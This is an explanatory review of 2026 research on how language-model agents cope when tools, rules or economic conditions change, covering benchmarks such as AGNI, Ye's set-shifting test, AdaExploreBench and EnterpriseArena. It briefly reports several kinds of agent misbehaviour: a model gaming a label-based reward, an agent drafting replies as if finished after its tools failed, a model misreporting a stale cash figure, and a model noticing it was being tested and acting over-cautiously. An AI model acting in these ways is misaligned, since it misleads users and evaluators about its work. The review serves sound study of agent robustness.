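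A different experiment also found that agents often see evidence without using it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions inside the environments of ordinary tasks. On Terminal-Bench, agents came across the solution file in 79 to 81 per cent of attempts but opened or ran it in 37 to 50 per cent. On AppWorld, a set of everyday digital tasks, they read that a command "returns the complete solution to this task" in over 90 per cent of attempts but used it in fewer than 7 per cent.

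An agent might avoid such a solution because using it looks like cheating, so these figures may overstate how much agents overlook. But GPT-OSS-120B interacted with the Terminal-Bench solutions in 37 per cent of attempts at high reasoning effort and 11 per cent at low effort, which suggests that limited attention is at least part of the cause.

### Training on altered computers

Singh and colleagues then trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, to see whether practice improves adaptation. Their main algorithm was GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. The model makes 16 attempts at a task, and each earns a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then makes the commands in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable. If all 16 attempts fail, they all have the same reward, so the model learns nothing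 from them.

They also used an extension of GRPO that Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, developed to learn from failed attempts too. The model must also predict what the terminal will print after each of its commands. Training minimises

L = L_GRPO + 0.05·L_output,

where L_output is large when the model gives a low probability to the output that actually appeared. A failed attempt can therefore still teach the model how the computer responds.

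Each training set contained 8,000 tasks. The ordinary set used only original environments. The unpaired set combined 4,000 original tasks with altered versions of 4,000 different ones, while the paired set contained 4,000 original tasks and an altered version of each. The table shows Qwen3-8B's success rates on Endless Terminals tasks not used in training.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Gap in points | Relative drop |
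|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 80% |
| GRPO, ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 80% |
| ECHO, ordinary tasks | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 62% |
| GRPO, unpaired altered tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 51% |
| GRPO, paired altered tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 51% |
| GRPO, paired, with labelled steps | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 | 41% |

Ordinary training raised both scores and widened the gap between them. With GRPO, the relative drop stayed at 80 per cent, so the model got better at the tasks but kept the same share of its successes after a change. ECHO also widened the gap in points, but it reduced the relative drop.

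ECHO's advantage may come from better knowledge of how terminals behave. Shrivastava and colleagues tested how well their models predicted the terminal's output in another model's attempts. ECHO greatly improved these predictions, while GRPO hardly changed them. A model rewarded for passing tests can therefore learn to solve more tasks without learning much about how the computer responds.

Training on altered environments raised success on altered tasks from 11.1 per cent to between 27 and 30 per cent, with almost no loss on the original tasks. This is the same remedy as training on varied levels in video games. ECHO scored nearly as high without training on any altered tasks. The comparison of altered training sets used only GRPO, so it doesn't show whether combining ECHO with altered environments would work better than either alone.

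For the last row of the table, the model had to label each command's purpose as execute, inspect, diagnose, revise or verify. Just adding this requirement to the instructions of the model trained on paired tasks raised its score on altered tasks from 29.5 to 32.6 per cent. Training with the labels from the start raised it to 37.9 per cent.

Rewarding the model for particular kinds of step was less useful. In one version, it earned a small bonus if it followed a failure with a "diagnose" or "revise" label and then tried new fixes. It came to use one of these labels soon after 88 per cent of failures, up from 32 per cent, but the share of its commands that failed rose from 17 to 41 per cent. Its success on altered tasks fell to 25.1 per cent. The labels had accompanied good problem-solving, but rewarding them made the model use them more often without solving problems better. Two other bonus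 schemes raised the score by less than one point.

Training on altered tasks also helped the larger Qwen3-14B, which rose from 24.6 to 35.5 per cent on altered tasks with the paired training set. The gains were much smaller in absolute terms on TB-Lite, where Qwen3-8B rose from 2.7 to 5.0 per cent. The same pipeline produced the altered tasks for both training and testing, so the models may partly have learned the kinds of change AGNI tends to make.

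In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to use tools in a small simulated environment, either by imitating examples or by reinforcement learning, until it performed almost perfectly under fixed conditions. They then renamed tools, changed the format of results or altered what a tool computed, for instance by making it multiply by 0.1 instead of 0.5 and updating its description to match. Agents trained either way did worse after such changes. Adding disturbances to the examples made the agents trained by imitation more robust.

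Lv and colleagues also found that agents trained by reinforcement learning had trouble recognising when a task was impossible. AGNI can't test this, because it discards every altered task that has no solution.

Narrow training can also reduce an agent's exploration, which a single success rate does not show. Engländer and colleagues fine-tuned one model on AppWorld and another on a broader range of terminal tasks, then tested both on AppWorld with the planted solutions. The AppWorld model did better on a single attempt (44.2 against 34.5 per cent) but slightly worse when any one of ten attempts could succeed (65.8 against 69.0 per cent). It had learned to carry out the usual approach more reliably but explored fewer of the alternatives that an agent needs when that approach stops working.

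### Why the gap is not a failure rate

AGNI keeps a change only if it breaks the original solution, so its results show what happens when an important assumption fails, not how often one fails in use. If one task in 50 involved such a change, average success on Endless Terminals would fall only from 84.1 to 83.5 per cent. These failures would matter more where the software changes often or where a single failure does serious damage.

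The changes are mostly believable. GPT-5.5 also rated the test pairs from 1 to 5, giving 72 per cent of them a 4 or 5 for whether the condition could arise in practice and 87 per cent a 4 or 5 for how faithfully AGNI had reproduced it. These ratings measure plausibility rather than frequency. Singh and colleagues also chose the final test pairs to cover a range of difficulty and realism, so the mix doesn't reflect how common each kind of change is.

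GPT-5.5's many roles could bias its own scores in either direction. AGNI includes only tasks that GPT-5.5 can sometimes solve, which raises its scores, but the changes target its habits, which lowers them. Automatic tests decide whether an attempt succeeds, so success doesn't depend on a model's opinion. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that using language models to select tasks and analyse attempts may introduce biases that their checks don't remove.

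Each altered task contains one change, made before the agent starts, so the results don't show how agents handle several changes at once or a change made partway through a task.

### Results from newer models

Newer models than GPT-5.5 have since appeared, including Claude Fable 5. Terminal-Bench's own leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5 at 80.4 per cent and GPT-5.5 at 78.2 per cent on the unaltered tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a difference within the margin of error. Both used Terminus 2, the program that also connected the models to the terminal in the AGNI tests. The AGNI results show that even a clear lead on unaltered tasks would not reliably predict how well a model adapts.

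*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer models on tasks altered in a different way, by changing the information given to the agent, such as the user's request, a written procedure, notes from earlier work or the description of a tool. Each change removed information, added irrelevant information or introduced an error. Ten models attempted 25 tasks from each of two collections, APEX-Agents (professional work in banking, consulting and law) and Toolathlon (long jobs across several software applications), along with 12 altered versions of each task.

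| Model | APEX-Agents: score and relative drop | Toolathlon: score and relative drop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 → 80.6 (5.7%) | 34.0 → 29.7 (12.6%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 → 68.2 (15.8%) | 32.0 → 28.3 (11.6%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 → 80.3 (4.4%) | 32.0 → 24.1 (24.7%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 (46.6%) | 28.0 → 21.4 (23.6%) |
| Average of ten models | 70.3 → 55.0 (21.8%) | 25.0 → 18.4 (26.4%) |

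On average, the three most capable models lost less than half as much as the others, but the link between capability and robustness was weak and not statistically significant. These drops aren't directly comparable with AGNI's, because Xu and colleagues did not select changes based on whether they broke a previously working solution.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash's robustness depended heavily on the kind of change. It had the smallest relative drop of any model on AGNI's Endless Terminals tasks, but in *AgentPerturb* it had the largest on APEX-Agents. An altered computer often produces an error message, but a false figure in a document may not. Xu and colleagues examined 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had solved the original task but failed an altered one. It did not mention that anything might be wrong in 27 of them, and it never suggested in any of the 30 that its instructions, notes or tools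 had been altered.

Subtle changes did more harm than obvious ones in a closer analysis of another model, Hunyuan-3-High. Falsifying a tool's description lowered success by 21.1 points, while removing a tool lowered it by 5.3. Each figure comes from just 19 altered tasks, but the pattern fits the AGNI runs in which GPT-5.5 missed problems that produced no error.

Some newer models handle particular changes very well. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave tools meaningless names and reassigned half of the names between tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 completed all 20 five-task episodes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 35 per cent and GPT-5.4 none. With random tool failures and time limits added, Claude Sonnet 5 completed no episodes, and the best model without an added memory completed 25 per cent. *AdaExploreBench* (2026), which changes hidden rules, also found that current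 agents are still limited both in exploring and in revising what they have learned.

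## Language-model agents when tools or rules change during a task

In the altered terminal tasks, the change was in place before the agent's first command, so the agent had formed no habit during the session. In longer jobs, a tool or rule can change after it has worked dozens of times. The agent's parameters stay fixed, so it has to adapt by reading its record of the session. Most of that record describes conditions that no longer hold.

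### A card-sorting test for tools

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists have used since the 1940s, a person matches cards that differ in colour, shape and number of symbols. The experimenter says whether each match is right or wrong but doesn't state the matching rule. After a run of correct matches, the rule changes without warning. Someone who keeps sorting by colour after colour is no longer the rule makes a perseverative error. Set-shifting is the ability to drop the old rule and adopt the new one.

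*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) replaces the cards with software tools. The agent is an assistant that handles up to 90 requests in one session, such as finding a time for two people to meet. Three groups of tools, A, B and C, are meant to look up free times. They take the same inputs and differ only in their names and descriptions. Only one group works at any time, and tools in the other two return only a failure message.

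Group A worked for the first 15 requests and group B for the next 25. Ye then saved the session and continued it in three ways: A started working again, C worked for the first time, or B kept working. All three continuations share the same history, so the one without a change serves as a control, and any difference from it must come from the change rather than the length of the session. After request 65, Ye split each of the two continuations with a change in three again.

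Ye's two main measures are request completion and set-shifting accuracy. A request counts as completed if the agent calls at least one working lookup tool, gathers the other information it needs and takes no forbidden action. To calculate set-shifting accuracy, Ye takes the share of lookup calls that go to the working group in each period after a change and multiplies these shares together, so an agent with shares of 0.8 and 0.5 scores 0.4. The two measures can diverge, because an agent that calls one tool from every group for each request completes them all, but only a third of its lookup calls go to the working group.

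The table shows completion rates between requests 41 and 65, from 16 runs per model.

| Model | B still works (control) | A works again | C works for the first time | Loss from the change to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% | 11 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% | 28 points |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% | 40 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% | 41 points |

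Every model did worst when the working group was one that had never worked before.

### Fixed routines and hedging

DeepSeek, MiMo and Gemini often settled on a routine within a few requests of a change. In at least half of the periods after a change, they called the same combination of groups on every request. GPT-5.5 did so in 9 per cent of these periods.

In one run, DeepSeek started with the group A tools and did not adapt to either later change. At request 41, it tried two A tools, wrote "All failed", took possible times from a time-zone tool and drafted the message anyway. It did the same for the next 24 requests, changing only the names and the date.

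Some of these failures aren't perseverative errors, because the agent had never formed a habit to repeat. Ye checked which runs had settled on group B before the change to C. DeepSeek had done so in 12 of 16 runs and Gemini in 10. When those runs failed to call C, DeepSeek went back to B in 100 per cent of cases and Gemini in 93 per cent, which is the classic perseverative error. MiMo had settled on B in only two runs, so its main problem was finding a reliable group in the first place.

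GPT-5.5 succeeded mainly by hedging, as it kept calling other groups alongside the working one. As a result, it had one of the lowest set-shifting accuracies of the four models and the highest completion rate after the change to C. Claude Opus 4.8 followed the same pattern in six runs and completed 99 per cent of requests after that change. Hedging requires extra calls and time but protects the agent against the next failure, so a low set-shifting accuracy is not always a fault.

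Ye then added an instruction to reuse whichever tool had last succeeded and to switch groups as soon as it failed.

| Model | Accuracy without the instruction | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

With the instruction, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek always called C when it was the working group. They can therefore switch, but the instruction gave them the best strategy for this test, so the result doesn't show that they would work it out themselves. Much of GPT-5.5's gain also came from dropping unnecessary calls. The instruction would work badly with tools that occasionally fail at random, because the agent would abandon a good tool after every failure.

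The tools' descriptions also affected the routines. For two other sets of tools, Ye described the groups either as parts of one service or as rival providers. In 53 of 64 matched pairs, agents called fewer groups per request when the groups were described as rivals. Calling fewer groups helped only if the agents settled on the right one, and Gemini often settled on a wrong one.

### Hidden rules that drift

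*AdaExploreBench* changes a rule instead of a tool. The agent handles a series of cases, each described by several numbers, and picks one of four responses of increasing strength for each. In a cybersecurity setting, for example, it might decide how forcefully to respond to an alert. A hidden rule determines the best response from only some of the numbers. Before each batch of cases, the agent may design its own test cases and see what every response would earn.

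Partway through the task, the rule changes without notice. One factor is replaced by another, and a third reverses its effect, so that a high value now calls for a weaker response instead of a stronger one. In the table, a score of 0 means random choice and 100 means perfect choice. Change recognition compares the changes the agent reports with the actual changes, and both missed changes and falsely reported ones lower it.

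| Model | Score | Different test cases per episode | Change recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3 | 88 | 63.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 99 | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9 | 113 | 44.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7 | 42 | 25.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 23 | 10.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 20.6 | 13 | 10.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3 | 8 | 13.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 5 | 6.3% |

Removing the rule change raised the average score by only 6.2 points, but this understates the damage because the average includes cases before the change and the weakest models, which had learned so little that their scores could fall by almost nothing. In the first batch after the change, the six models that had been doing clearly better than chance lost 26.9 points on average. In the last two batches, they were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level. Without the change, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored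 14.7 points higher, while GPT-6 Sol's score was hardly different.

In 36.3 per cent of the episodes where the comparison was possible, agents described the rule identically before and after it changed. They had particular trouble with reversals. In 17.7 per cent of episodes they identified the factor that had left and the one that had replaced it but missed the reversal, while in 4.1 per cent they identified the reversal but missed the substitution. One likely reason is that a reversed factor still matters, so an agent that checks only whether each factor matters will not detect the reversal.

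### A grid game with several disturbances

In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) combined change with other difficulties in a grid game. The agent must collect three pieces of a key and open a door, but it sees only the 25 cells around it, sometimes wrongly, and some cells stay hidden until it uses energy to reveal them. Hazards spread, general conditions can shift every 25 steps, and the game moves the agent to a fixed spot every 50 steps. After 100 steps, the agent's actions may become less reliable or more costly.

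With all of this active, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash each won 48 to 50 per cent of 50 games on a 6 × 6 grid and 26 to 38 per cent on a 10 × 10 grid. GPT-5 mini won 34 per cent on the smaller grid and 30 per cent on the larger one, and Qwen3 won almost no games. The models' ranking changed with grid size. These figures don't show how much of the difficulty comes from change, because the agents faced everything at once.

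Pezeshkpour and Hruschka therefore switched off all the disturbances, then varied four of them one at a time: errors in the observations, hidden cells, spreading hazards and forced moves. Faster-spreading hazards generally lowered the success rate, but other disturbances sometimes seemed to help. GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when it was forcibly moved every ten steps, perhaps because each forced move revealed new parts of the map without the model having to explore.

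These results come from only five games per setting. An agent with a true success rate of 60 per cent wins two or fewer games out of five about 32 per cent of the time, so many of the peaks and dips could be due to chance. The separate tests also left out the shifts in general conditions and the drift in the agent's own abilities. The game shows that these models often fail in a messy environment, but the results don't reliably measure how much of that failure is due to change alone.

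### Repeating what has worked

In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied how habits form when the rules stay the same. They wrote 20 text games with unfamiliar rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. Agents and students played each game several times and had to discover the rules from the results.

In games that repeated exactly, the agents' successive attempts were more alike than those of the three best human players (average similarity of 0.66 against 0.54). After a worse attempt, these players set a new personal best on the next one 33 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for agents. One agent that was combining ingredients to make gems failed several times, concluded that more valuable gems were impossible and went back to recipes it knew.

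Peak scores averaged 84.3 for the best human player of each game and 80.1 for Claude Opus 5.5, the best agent in the comparison. But Claude Opus 5.5 had the higher average over all attempts, 61.0 against 53.5. The comparison also favours people because Li and colleagues picked the top players from 21 to 30 students per game by their highest score, which tends to select those whose experiments happened to succeed. Repetition is a reasonable way to earn steady points while the rules hold, but it becomes a disadvantage when they change because the agent has tried few alternatives.

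Agents also had trouble when a game's characters, menus or layout changed on each attempt but its rule stayed the same. In these games, Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 2.23 points per attempt, compared with 4.90 when everything repeated. Claude Opus 5 improved by 3.51 points, compared with 4.10. Weaker agents sometimes remembered which menu position had worked but not why, so they chose it again after the menu had changed.

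### Why the record of the session matters

Request 41 in Ye's test can be worded the same whether group B or group C is working. The agent can learn which one to use only from the results of recent calls. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* that any agent that does well in such situations must retain this information from earlier steps.

Suppose two hidden conditions require different actions in the same state, with no action that is good in both. Let ρ be the lowest probability with which a near-optimal agent reaches that state, T the latest step at which this happens, γ the discount on later rewards, and Δ the least that a wrong action costs there. If the agent's expected loss, compared with the best policy for each condition, is below

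½ · ρ · γ^T · Δ

in both conditions, then its memory on reaching the state must differ between them. With ρ = 1, γ = 0.9, T = 10 and Δ = 1, the threshold is ½ × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.17.

An agent loses at least 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, if it takes a wrong action at step ten. If the agent's memory had the same distribution in both conditions, the agent would take an action suited to the first condition with the same probability p in each. It would then be wrong with probability 1 − p in the first condition and at least p in the second. One of these probabilities is at least a half, so the agent would lose at least 0.17 on average in at least one condition.

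The closer an agent is to optimal, the more its memory must differ between the conditions. An agent that loses only 0.05 in each condition must have memory distributions at least 0.71 apart, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). This requirement weakens quickly with delay. If the agent reaches the state at step 50, the threshold is about 0.003, so the theorem constrains only agents extremely close to optimal.

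Yamin and colleagues illustrated the result with a corridor that ends in a fork. In some episodes the "up" and "down" controls are swapped, and the agent has to find out by trying one. An agent without memory reached the right end in 19 per cent of episodes, because it often failed to commit to a direction at the fork. Picking a direction at random and sticking to it would have succeeded in 50 per cent. An agent that also received its last few positions and actions succeeded in 88 per cent. On the first visit to the fork, the agents' internal states did not indicate whether the controls were swapped. On later visits, a simple classifier could determine this from the internal states of the agents with memory at least 97 per cent of the time.

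The theorem assumes that the hidden condition stays fixed within each episode. It explains why an agent needs a record to tell a session in which B works from one in which C works, but it doesn't cover a session that switches from B to C. In such a session, the agent must also stop relying on the part of its record from before the switch. The theorem also doesn't show that having a record is enough. DeepSeek kept using group A even though all its failed calls were in its context.

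### Old evidence, exploration or missing errors

Old evidence can outweigh new evidence if an agent assumes that its environment hasn't changed. Suppose a tool works 25 times and then fails twice. Its overall success rate is still 93 per cent, so an agent that makes this assumption would have reason to keep using it. Suppose another agent allows for change, and knows that a working tool fails at random 10 per cent of the time and that there was a 4 per cent chance of a permanent breakdown just before the first failure. After one failure, the probability of a breakdown is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.96 × 0.1), or 29 per cent. After two it is 81 per cent, so this agent would have reason to stop using the tool.

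Language models also tend to copy their own earlier turns. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) found that models stuck to their previous answer about as strongly when it was misleading as when it was sound. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared agents that kept their full history with agents that periodically lost all but the latest exchange. Over eight kinds of task, the deletions raised the average score of the small model Qwen3-8B from 54.4 to 68.9 and that of GPT-4o-mini from 64.6 to 71.1. The rules of these tasks didn't change, so the full history lowered scores even though it wasn't out of date.

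Deleting the record doesn't always help, though. In Li and colleagues' games, Kimi K3 averaged 48.0 with complete records of its earlier attempts, 40.4 with lessons it had written for itself and 31.9 with nothing from earlier attempts. Claude Opus 5 did about as well with written lessons as with full records. But written lessons can present a guess as a rule. After one combination failed in the gem game, an automatic method for improving the agent's instructions ruled out many others, including one that would have worked.

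Too little exploration is another plausible cause, as in the two-option problem. But when *AdaExploreBench* forced agents to run tests before every batch, the average score fell by 2.0 points, even though the average number of different test cases rose from 33.9 to 53.8. When agents could instead keep the details of the cases they had already handled, the average score rose by 9.4 points. This suggests that agents can learn from good evidence but choose poor tests. Qwen3.8-27B, however, tested less when it had more evidence and did worse, probably because it relied on evidence from before the change.

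One MiMo run in Ye's test shows that an agent can make more calls without exploring new options. When C became the working group, the agent increased its lookup calls from three per request to eight, all of them to groups A and B.

Agents may miss a fault when the tool returns an answer instead of an error. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) introduced faults into the tools of six models. The agents reported a problem in 91.3 per cent of runs when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8 per cent when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8 per cent of runs without an added fault, so some of the reports in the faulty runs were probably not responses to the fault. Telling the agents to check every result made no difference. Models that reason at length before acting noticed faults less often than ordinary versions of the same models,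 though they changed their plans more often.

This can't explain the rigid routines in Ye's test, where every call to the wrong group returned a failure. Ye also tried a clearer message saying that the tool was temporarily unavailable. Set-shifting accuracy barely changed for GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek, although only five GPT-5.5 runs and four DeepSeek runs used the new message. Those agents had difficulty responding after an error. As in the terminal tasks, an agent can notice a failure without diagnosing it or revising its strategy.

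### What in-context learning can achieve under change

A model with fixed parameters can still adapt quickly. *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a transformer learning only from its context can match the best possible regret rate in changing bandit problems, including the T^(2/3) rate for a bounded amount of change. The proof covers what a transformer can do after suitable training, and it doesn't show that general-purpose language models have learned to do this.

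Simple experiments show that some language models can adapt quickly when rules change. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), people and language models learned which response went with each stimulus, and then the pairings reversed without warning. Accuracy fell to nearly zero for both on the first trial after the reversal, but after a single error they reversed their other responses too. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that all the language models tested except DeepSeek made more correct matches than human participants in a text version of the card-sorting test.

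Not all language models adapt well when rewards change. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model trained to imitate people's choices in psychology experiments, on a task with two options whose rewards swap once. Although its training data had included a similar task, Centaur adapted only weakly on average, and in some runs it repeated one choice to the end.

In card sorting, the agent's only task is to find the current rule. There are only a few possible rules, and every move brings feedback. In Ye's test, the agent has to arrange meetings. It can write a reply that looks finished without a working lookup tool, and nothing in the request suggests that the choice of tool deserves attention. These differences probably explain much of the gap between the two results, at least for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek, since adding one instruction produced the missing behaviour.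 They don't explain the results for MiMo and Gemini, which hardly changed when given the same instruction.

Run and Ding suggest that training could be another cause, because if old evidence never becomes invalid during training, nothing teaches a model when to discount it. They also warn that an average score can hide the problem, since an agent that recovers immediately after each change may score the same overall as one that does very well between changes and collapses after them. They propose giving the agent a record with both old and new evidence and testing whether it acts on the evidence that still holds.

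## Language models managing a company's cash through a downturn

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests language models in EnterpriseArena, a simulation in which a model acts as chief financial officer of a lending company for 132 months, during which economic conditions turn from good to bad. Adapting late is riskier here than with a broken tool, which an agent can stop using at the next request. A company that runs out of cash cannot continue, and if it waits to seek outside money until the shortage is obvious, the money may arrive too late.

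### One action a month

The company lends to consumers. It starts with $15 million in cash, 5,000 borrowers who owe an average of $10,000 each, and no debt of its own. Each month the model can make up to 20 enquiries, such as checking the cash balance, reading old accounts, looking up market data or forecasting cash flow. It then either closes the books, asks for funding or passes. Closing the books updates the accounts, but the company can't seek funding in the same month. The model's conversation history resets every month, so the model must use a notepad to keep information for later months.

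If cash falls below zero in any month, the run ends with a score of zero. A company that survives scores five times its revenue over the last twelve months, plus its cash, minus $5,000 for every enquiry.

The chance that a funding request succeeds is a market factor multiplied by a company factor. When the company sells shares, its factor is 0.75ⁿ after n successful rounds, or 0.42 after three. When it borrows, the factor depends on L, the ratio of debt to equity:

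max(0, 1 − 1.5·max(0, L − 0.5)).

Borrowing carries no penalty up to L = 0.5 and becomes impossible at about 1.17. Losses reduce equity and so raise L, which makes loans harder to get just when the company needs them. A successful request brings in 70 to 100 per cent of the amount requested. The money arrives after a delay of one to six months, each equally likely.

### How late a reactive rule can act

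An example with invented figures shows why the delay matters. A company with 15 in cash breaks even until a downturn starts, then loses 4 a month. Its cash falls to 11, 7, 3 and then −1, so new money has to arrive before the fourth loss. The table assumes that the request for new money succeeds and brings in enough to last.

| When the company asks | Longest delay it can survive | Chance that the money arrives in time |
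|---|---|---|
| Three months before the first loss | 6 months | 100% |
| One month before the first loss | 4 months | 67% |
| Month of the first loss | 3 months | 50% |
| Month of the second loss | 2 months | 33% |
| Month of the third loss | 1 month | 17% |
| Month of the fourth loss | None | 0% |

A purely reactive rule, which asks for money only when losses begin, therefore survives at most half the time. Requests can also fail. Suppose each has a 40 per cent chance of success during the downturn, and the company learns the outcome at once and asks again the next month if necessary. Its chance of survival is then

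0.4 × 1/2 + 0.6 × 0.4 × 1/3 + 0.6² × 0.4 × 1/6 ≈ 0.30.

A reserve makes it unnecessary to predict when the downturn will start. It must cover

monthly loss × (months of delay before a successful request + longest funding delay).

If the company asks successfully in the month of the first loss, it needs 24 in cash, which is 4 a month for 6 months. If it notices the problem two months later, it needs 32, and every rejected request adds another 4. A rule of thumb can still work here. "Ask for money when cash is below 24" is as simple as "ask for money when cash is falling", but a company following it would have raised funds while business was still good.

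### What the models did

Han and colleagues tested eleven models and two experienced finance professionals. The table gives average results for the professionals and seven of the models. The other four (DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Small-24B and Mixtral-8x7B) never survived.

| | Runs that survived | Money raised | Highest cash balance | Months spent closing the books | Months passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
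| Professionals | 100% | $207m | $181m | 94% | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | $92m | $100m | 28% | 58% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 50% | $62m | $54m | 10% | 83% |
| GLM-5 | 20% | $73m | $78m | 10% | 82% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | $31m | $56m | 26% | 70% |
| Llama-3-8B | 20% | $27m | $52m | 17% | 61% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20% | $26m | $52m | 0% | 95% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | $2m | $39m | 1% | 99% |

Only 16 per cent of the models' runs survived, and most failures came between months 40 and 60. The professionals built up more than $150 million in the first 20 months. They made only four or five funding requests each over the eleven years, but the requests were large. Qwen3.5-9B, with 9 billion parameters, survived four runs in five, while Qwen3.5-397B, from the same family but with 397 billion parameters, survived one in five.

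In a run that Han and colleagues describe, GPT-5.4 first worked out that lending used far more cash than the business brought in, and that the company had to slow growth or raise money soon to survive. It dropped that conclusion after a forecast with the default assumptions showed cash doubling within a year. Cash did rise, to about $40 million by month 24. GPT-5.4 treated the balance as proof that the company was safe and chose to pass every month. But the forecast had also shown the loan portfolio shrinking, and a lender that collects old loans faster than it makes new ones can build up cash while its future income declines.

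The balance fell to $1.9 million in month 34, recovered to about $15 million and then fell again. In month 58, GPT-5.4 described its cash as healthy at $6.3 million, but that was the previous month's figure, and the company had $0.55 million left. The company ran out of cash a month later. Even if a request for money in month 57 had succeeded, the money would have had to arrive within two months, which happens at most a third of the time.

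Qwen3.5-397B failed in a different way. It ran about 45 forecasts in 33 months, mostly to test rates of loan growth, but never closed the books to find out why the portfolio was shrinking while its plan assumed growth. It had $261,000 left when it finally requested emergency funding.

### Did the survivors foresee the downturn?

Han and colleagues conclude that the professionals anticipated the downturn and most models didn't. The models' failures are clear, but the evidence of foresight is weak, because a large reserve raises the final score in this simulation whatever the economy does. Money from selling shares counts in full towards the score. Real companies have to weigh a reserve against its cost, but the score subtracts nothing for the stake that existing owners give up. Under the published formulas, the chance that a share sale succeeds also doesn't depend on the amount requested.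 A few very large share sales early on would therefore be a good strategy even if no downturn ever came.

Qwen3.5-9B made its first funding request by month 3. Its recorded reasoning suggests that it did so because the loan portfolio was shrinking and it aimed to grow "aggressively", not to prepare for the downturn, though the money did protect it. Frequent requests weren't enough by themselves, since Llama-3-8B sought funding in 17 per cent of months, compared with 13.5 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B, and usually failed.

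The professionals' results also call for caution. Two experts checked the simulator's full trajectory before the experiment, and their years of experience match those of the two professionals who provided the human baseline. If these were the same two people, the professionals may have known roughly when conditions would worsen.

The number of runs is small too. If the two Qwen models were equally good and five of their ten runs survived, a split at least as uneven as four to one would occur about 21 per cent of the time. The 16 per cent figure corresponds to nine survivals in 55 runs, with five runs per model. Gemini-3.1-Pro's 50 per cent survival rate is impossible with five runs, though, and the spread of its results suggests it had only two.

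Every run also followed the same economic path, taken from real data for January 2015 to December 2025 with the dates disguised. Only the company's own results varied at random. On a single path, an agent that habitually raises money early looks the same as one that reads the warning signs. Moving the downturn to a different month, or removing it, would help to tell them apart and would show how much of the damage the economy caused. Months 40 to 60 correspond roughly to mid-2018 to the start of 2020, before the pandemic, and GPT-5.4's cash had already started to fall after month 24.

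None of the eleven models is among the strongest available now, so the survival rate says little about what current models would do.

### Newer models in simulated shops

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested models on running a simulated vending machine and found that performance often deteriorated over long runs, even though each task was simple. Recent models have done much better at keeping a small business going. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* makes the business less predictable, with late deliveries and trusted suppliers that can go out of business. A model that relies on one supplier may have to find another while its machine empties. Each model starts with $500 and has a year to make money, but the run ends early if it fails to pay a $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

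The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Gemini 4 Carbon had reached an average of $16,484 and GPT-6 Astra $15,515 by November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628. It placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices and paid about 40 per cent more than necessary for the same goods. It also recognised that it was being tested and suspected that a supplier's closure was a trap. Andon Labs attributed only part of its low score to an unwillingness to take risks, but caution can still lose money when it means paying more for goods.

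Newer models don't always score higher. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, while the older Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, far more than either model. A year's profit depends on bargaining, pricing and stock control together, so it doesn't show how much a model loses when a supplier fails.

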